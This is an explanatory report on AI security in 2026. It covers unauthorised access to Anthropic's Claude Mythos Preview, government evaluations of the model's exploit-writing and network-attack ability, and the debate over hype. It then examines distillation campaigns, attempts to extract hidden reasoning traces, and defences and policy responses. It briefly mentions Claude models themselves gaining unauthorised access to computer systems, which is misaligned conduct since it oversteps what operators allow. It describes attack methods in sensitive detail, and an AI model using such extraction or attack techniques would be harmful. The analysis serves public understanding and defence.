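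The harm OpenAI feared did not appear, and other developers had meanwhile produced alternatives, as The Decoder recounts in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the gradual release had achieved much, since others could easily reproduce the work, but she thought it might set a useful precedent. The delay did leave some time for preparation, and OpenAI's six-month report listed outside research that included a tool for detecting machine-written text.

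OpenAI gave everyone a weaker version of GPT-2, whereas Anthropic gave its strongest model to a few organisations. Anthropic also had better evidence of danger, because it had found specific flaws in software that people were using, and the maintainers could check whether the flaws were real. OpenAI could only predict what people might do with fake text. Huyen's objection still applies to Mythos, because a restricted release protects nobody once another developer offers a similar model without restrictions.

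### Unauthorised use from the first day

A handful of members of a private online forum were using Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval on the day of its restricted release. They had used it regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) appeared on 21 April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with leaked information about the company's earlier practices to guess where the model was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

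Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It told CBS News that it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment or in its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic apparently had not noticed the group before Bloomberg's enquiry, though it has not said so.

The group did not use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity purposes, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source, whose account Arab News relayed in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It reportedly kept to simple tasks such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this to an attempt to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, monitoring only for dangerous requests would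 have missed the group, and Anthropic would have had to check who was sending the requests.

*Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access to the model, but the only public evidence that nobody in the group attempted an attack is the word of Bloomberg's source. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed or denied this claim, though it could probably have checked it against its records of the group's requests.

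David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so someone unauthorised would eventually get it too. He also claimed that if "some random Discord online forum" could reach the model, China already had, but this was a guess and he offered no evidence for it.

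His point about the number of users is more convincing, but the group got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, so a shorter list of partners would not necessarily have kept it out. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* identifies the weakness more precisely, criticising Anthropic for relying on contractors' environments instead of technical controls to restrict access. The security requirements Anthropic announced in June for new partners would not solve this problem unless they also applied to its contractors.

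No report claims that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access once it found how the group got in. But the group could have started searching for software flaws on the same day as the defenders, in which case Project Glasswing would have given the defenders no head start over the group.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still under way in late April and that the extent of the access was unclear. The security changes Anthropic described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) were a response to later incidents, in which Claude models themselves gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Anthropic has therefore left several basic questions open, including when the group lost access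 and whether it also reached other Anthropic models, as Tom's Hardware suggested it might have.

### What Mythos Preview could do

How serious the unauthorised access was depends on how capable the model was. To attack a computer system, an attacker usually finds a flaw in its software and then writes an exploit, which is code or a specially prepared input that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them.

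Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two models by having them write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox web browser. The flaws were in the part of Firefox that runs the small programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Understanding AI reports success rates of less than 1% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview.

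Most of the 181 successes used the same two flaws in Firefox, and when the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, had already fixed all the flaws in the browser's next version. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from taking over the rest of the computer, so the exploits would not have given an attacker control of a normal user's machine. The difference between the two models' results is still striking.

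Anthropic's researchers also looked for previously unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and told Mythos Preview, in effect, to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model, each concentrating on a different file, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

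One of the flaws was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any computer that accepted ordinary internet connections and ran OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed, making two conditions true that should never be true together. The system then tried to write to an invalid memory address and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

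Some Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on another computer, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is more worrying than the OpenBSD discovery because it means an attacker might need much less expertise.

The most useful independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared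 with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed in a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system.

In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first successes on Cooling Tower suggest that the model had improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

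AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, no human defenders tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The charge of exaggeration

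Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but others had similar suspicions. The software developer Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified in this case.

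Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict the model. Understanding AI points out that the company was short of computing power and had described Mythos in the leaked draft as very expensive to run. A restricted release also makes it harder for competitors to study a new model, but this seems less likely to have been decisive, because Anthropic gave access to two rivals, Google and Microsoft, although only for cybersecurity work. The shortage of computing power is a more plausible motive, though Anthropic could also have been worried about hacking.

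At launch, outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims, because publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a report's contents, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that it has not changed since the fingerprint was made. Until a report was published, readers had to trust the company's description of it.

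Some technical criticism came from people who had tried the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview. One described a real flaw of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the AI tools the project had used before. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already selected the relevant code, so AISLE's claim does not show that those models could have found the flaws in a whole program.

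Others noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined this argument and the other public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

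Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the fact that it was ahead of the trend.

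The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, the large amount of additional searching that Project Glasswing paid for, or both. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding, so Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was for a given budget. It thought that the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

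This partly vindicates the curl maintainers but does not undermine Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The sceptics' best evidence concerns finding flaws, whereas Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Firefox test both show a large improvement in exploiting them.

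AISI's results also support Anthropic, as Willison argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). He cited the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better in AISI's simulations the more AISI spent running it. If this holds for real software, defenders have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Large companies may be able to afford that, but many smaller ones and volunteer projects could not without help like Anthropic's free credits.

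Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were more than hype, and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. No one yet knows how well the model would perform against an organisation that detects an intrusion and tries to stop it. AISI is building simulations with active defences to find out.

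## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Anthropic could cut off the forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, because they had no copy of the model, but it cannot cut off a rival model already trained on Claude's answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute that grew during 2026 was about companies that distilled a competitor's model without permission.

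### How a student model learns from its teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 or more. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with". The teacher might give "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 8%, and spread the other 2% over all the other tokens. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) how to train a student to match all the teacher's probabilities, rather than just its top answer.

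Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the classical loss at one position in the text is

loss = −Σ p(v) · log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Mathematicians call this cross-entropy, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues also raised the "temperature" of both models, a setting that makes unlikely options count for more. At a temperature of 2, "milk" would rise from 8% to about 18%, leaving the rarest tokens aside. These smaller probabilities are useful because they tell the student that "milk" is a sensible continuation and "gravel" is not. A single correct answer would not tell it that.

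### What a paying customer can copy

A developer that distils its own model can read these probabilities directly. A customer who uses the model through an API usually gets only text, in which the teacher has already picked one token at each position. The customer can still train a student on that text, with a loss that counts only the tokens the teacher picked:

loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

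Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. Developers use the same loss, next-token cross-entropy, to train models on human writing.

If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to its probabilities, the two losses are equal on average. Someone could estimate those probabilities by sending the same prompt thousands of times and seeing "food" in about 60% of the answers and "milk" in 8%, but every answer costs money. With one answer per prompt, the student will probably see "food" and learn nothing about "milk". An outsider therefore needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

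Final answers also leave out how the teacher reached them. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "42", the student has only a token or two to learn from. A reasoning trace, the record of the steps a model writes before it answers, may contain thousands of tokens, and it shows a method the student can use on other problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* adds that raw traces include abandoned approaches and corrections, which make them richer training data. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide raw traces and give customers summaries.

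OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an attempt to measure how much the exact traces add. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy on the exact traces and the other on what a customer would see, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning.

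After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact traces usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hiding the traces therefore makes distillation less rewarding but still leaves a lot to learn from. Both copies OpenAI compared were distilled, so its result measures the extra value of the traces, not the value of distillation as a whole.

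A distiller can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If a frontier model supplies the scores, the student learns from its own attempts and isn't limited to copying the teacher's answers.

### Alpaca

Stanford's Alpaca, announced ten days after the LLaMA leak, was an early public demonstration of how cheap distillation could be. Rohan Taori and his colleagues began with 175 tasks written by people. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar tasks and answers, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight rented chips and cost less than $100.

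The researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, and the researchers warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. They soon took down the public demonstration. They also prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms banned customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models.

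Chinese researchers have published similar work. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. The investigation describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that was too small to need thousands of false accounts. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them.

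### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic described far larger campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

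MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. It was interested in agents, programming, data analysis and image interpretation, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

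DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, with over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, the judging role described above. It also asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

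A single request could look innocent. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

To identify the companies, Anthropic used internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases information from other providers that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, but it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

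Other American developers also reported similar activity. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. In a letter to a House committee dated 12 February 2026, it complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities and said such attacks had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

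### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts come to about 667 per account, few enough that an average account could pass for a busy customer's. Anthropic did not publish the length of the answers, but if they averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens and cost $800,000 at $25 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 4.6.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Answers averaging 10,000 tokens would cost $4 million, while cheaper models or shared subscriptions would reduce the cost. The estimate also leaves out the proxy services' fees and the cost of the text sent to Claude, which can be long in programming work. Still, any figure in this range is small next to the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, though the distiller also has to pay for its own base model, chips and engineers.

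### Larger campaigns and later accusations

Anthropic later reported much higher figures. In June 2026 it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, including the three from February.

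| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
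| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

These counts overstate the amount of new training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed the answers back without telling the customers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

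This exposed the customers' data to a company they had not chosen. One user, whom Anthropic believed to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they submitted surveillance footage of an individual. Another user sent DeepSeek a request containing working passwords for a Russian government database.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, saying it had seen a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

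Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*. The article raises the possibility that the campaign helped to train K3, but the campaign's busiest days came more than a week after the release, so requests made on those days could only have helped a later model. In October The Information reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and a new DeepSeek model had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* attributes this to unnamed people with direct knowledge. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

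### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. At the time OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

In September, China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation*.

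In at least one reported case, a US company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. But Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so using their answers does not require false accounts. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer Anthropic's complaint about fraud, stolen credentials and broken terms of service.

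Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, called the reaction to Anthropic's February announcement "notably skeptical". Anthropic's conduct weakens its moral case, but it doesn't affect whether the Chinese developers did what Anthropic alleges.

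### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have made the boldest claim about the effect of distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. The agencies inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Large campaigns are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much it improved their models.

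The agencies' dates also conflict with R1's release. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. But the twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used these to train later versions of V3, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

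DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February total, or 300 million tokens at the assumed length, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it reported using to train V3. This small share supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because developers normally use distilled answers late in training, when much smaller amounts matter. Alpaca, for example, needed only 52,000 examples. DeepSeek's share was also no longer small by July 2026, when it was sending Claude as many requests every four or five hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole February report.

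Controlled experiments are more informative than traffic counts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models on varying amounts of text from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

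Reasoning traces appear to transfer more than style. In a 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition after training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, compared with 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, so a rival that sees only summaries of that reasoning might gain less.

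Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and the use of agents from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It has an interest in that conclusion because it supports US controls on chip exports and argues that rapid Chinese progress, which came partly from American models, is not evidence against them. It also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. This is true of the training, especially reinforcement learning, but the distillers did not need their own chips to produce Claude's answers.

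Tests of finished models have not settled the question. Researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions gave 90 questions to several open-weight models and found that Kimi K3's reasoning closely resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts. DeepSeek's model and Inkling did not show this resemblance to Claude. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted*. A model can also pick up another's habits from text that people have posted online.

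Kimi K3 also did much worse than the leading American models on difficult hacking tasks. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how far each model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The American models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never gained full control. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would fit the finding that students improve most on what their training data covers, but Moonshot's smaller supply of chips could also explain it.

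People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also contributed to their progress. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a particular campaign improved a model. The experiments suggest that distillation probably improves reasoning and programming substantially. They do not support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work, because a student model also needs a good base model, which someone has to build.

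### Whether safeguards transfer

A distilled model can be less safe than its teacher even if it is less capable. The provider's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so the student does not inherit them. The student can still learn to refuse requests if the distiller leaves enough of the teacher's refusals in the training data.

Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" through distillation, but it published no test results to support this. Just Security makes a more cautious claim, citing academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training. A developer who distills a model can also add new restrictions, as DeepSeek apparently planned to do with political topics.

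Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks when AISI and its American counterpart asked it to. In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These tests don't show that distillation caused the weak safeguards, since Moonshot could have added stronger refusal training whatever data it had used.

In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, Moonshot said that the ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, to carry out attacks was "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". If that is accurate, Moonshot could have released a more dangerous model and chose not to, though an outsider would find this hard to verify.

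Restricting the topics that a teacher model will discuss offers only partial protection. Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. General skill at reasoning and programming is useful for both. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because Fable's stronger safeguards spoiled the results, and moved on to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

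### Defences and what they cost honest users

Providers can try to identify distillers, make the answers less useful to them, or both. Anthropic uses classifiers, which sort requests automatically, to look for signs of extraction, and compares activity across accounts to find coordinated groups. It can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and shares warning signs with other providers.

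Mistakes are unavoidable because some honest customers behave like distillers. The US agencies' warning signs include activity around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a company. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight could match all of them.

Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers when distillers are rare. Suppose distillers hold 10,000 of a provider's million accounts, and the detector catches 95% of those accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 accounts held by distillers and 9,900 held by honest customers.

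Some of the agencies' recommendations would make it hard to discover that a customer had been wrongly flagged as a distiller. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they advise providers to limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers, vary the style of the answers they get, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer could pay for the best model and receive a worse one, and a scientist testing the model might publish wrong results. Requiring proof of identity is more intrusive, but the customer knows about it and can object.

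Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers who see only a summary to find out why a model made a mistake. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, because distillers used such changes to expose the reasoning. Developers with these accounts who want to edit a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten it, now have to find another way.

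Both companies report large improvements. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Real attackers may find methods that OpenAI did not test. In October 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw that had allowed outside researchers to recover hidden reasoning from its frontier models.

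Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut distillers' data collection by about 90% to 99%. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still have about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to pass on R1's reasoning. The quality of the remaining exchanges therefore matters as much as their number.

Distillers can also buy or collect other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations. The requests in such records come from people with real questions, so they lack the repetitive pattern that exposes many distillers. A provider that finds the reseller can act against it, but cannot retrieve the records.

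### Washington's response

US lawmakers have begun to look at American companies that use Chinese models. A week after the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, opened an investigation. MeriTalk reports that they first wrote to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and had reportedly built a model on one of Moonshot's, and to Airbnb, which used an Alibaba model for customer service. They worried that unauthorised copies might reach American customers without the original safeguards. They did not announce any next steps.

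Just Security's article proposes acting against the distillers themselves, in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so suppliers would need a licence to sell them controlled US technology. If the companies continued distilling, the president could stop American cloud providers from renting them computing power for training, and finally bar Americans from all dealings with them. The stages would give the companies a reason to stop before the harshest penalties took effect.

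Existing criminal law is poorly suited to prosecuting distillation, because it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, and the United States could hardly enforce an indictment against someone in China. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress in May 2025 for a new law against intentional distillation that breaks a provider's terms of service. A law written that broadly could also reach domestic researchers such as the Alpaca team, which trained on OpenAI's answers despite a ban on using them for competing models.

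Sanctions could hurt the United States, because China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs and cannot yet refine in sufficient quantities. Companies under earlier restrictions have evaded them by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubted that the United States could stop distillation at all.

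Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes restrictions on distillation for another reason. He called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that limiting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has published open-weight models and would benefit from looser rules, but his argument also applies to small American developers, who use distillation because they cannot afford to train a frontier model. They could continue under a rule aimed at fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials, but not under a ban on training with another company's answers.

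## Open-weight models: how soon a closed model's abilities become public

In the summer of 2026, Chinese developers released open-weight models that could do much of what the best American models had done a few months earlier. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was already available. Distillation probably explains part of this progress, but none of these companies needed a copy of an American model's weights. Even if a developer keeps its own model perfectly secure, an equally capable one may be free to download some months later.

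### How to measure the lag

The usual method starts with an open-weight model's score on a test, or on an index that combines many tests, and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high. If the open model came out on date D and the closed model on date T, then

lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to calculate that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, but nobody can measure how long open models will take to reach Fable 5's level until one of them does.

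Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. In October 2025 the average lag was about three months, or 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Both open and closed models were improving quickly, and the gap had grown slightly.

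Hacking ability may spread at a different speed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers only hacking, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was an attack on a simulated network. In The Last Ones, a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.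 AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

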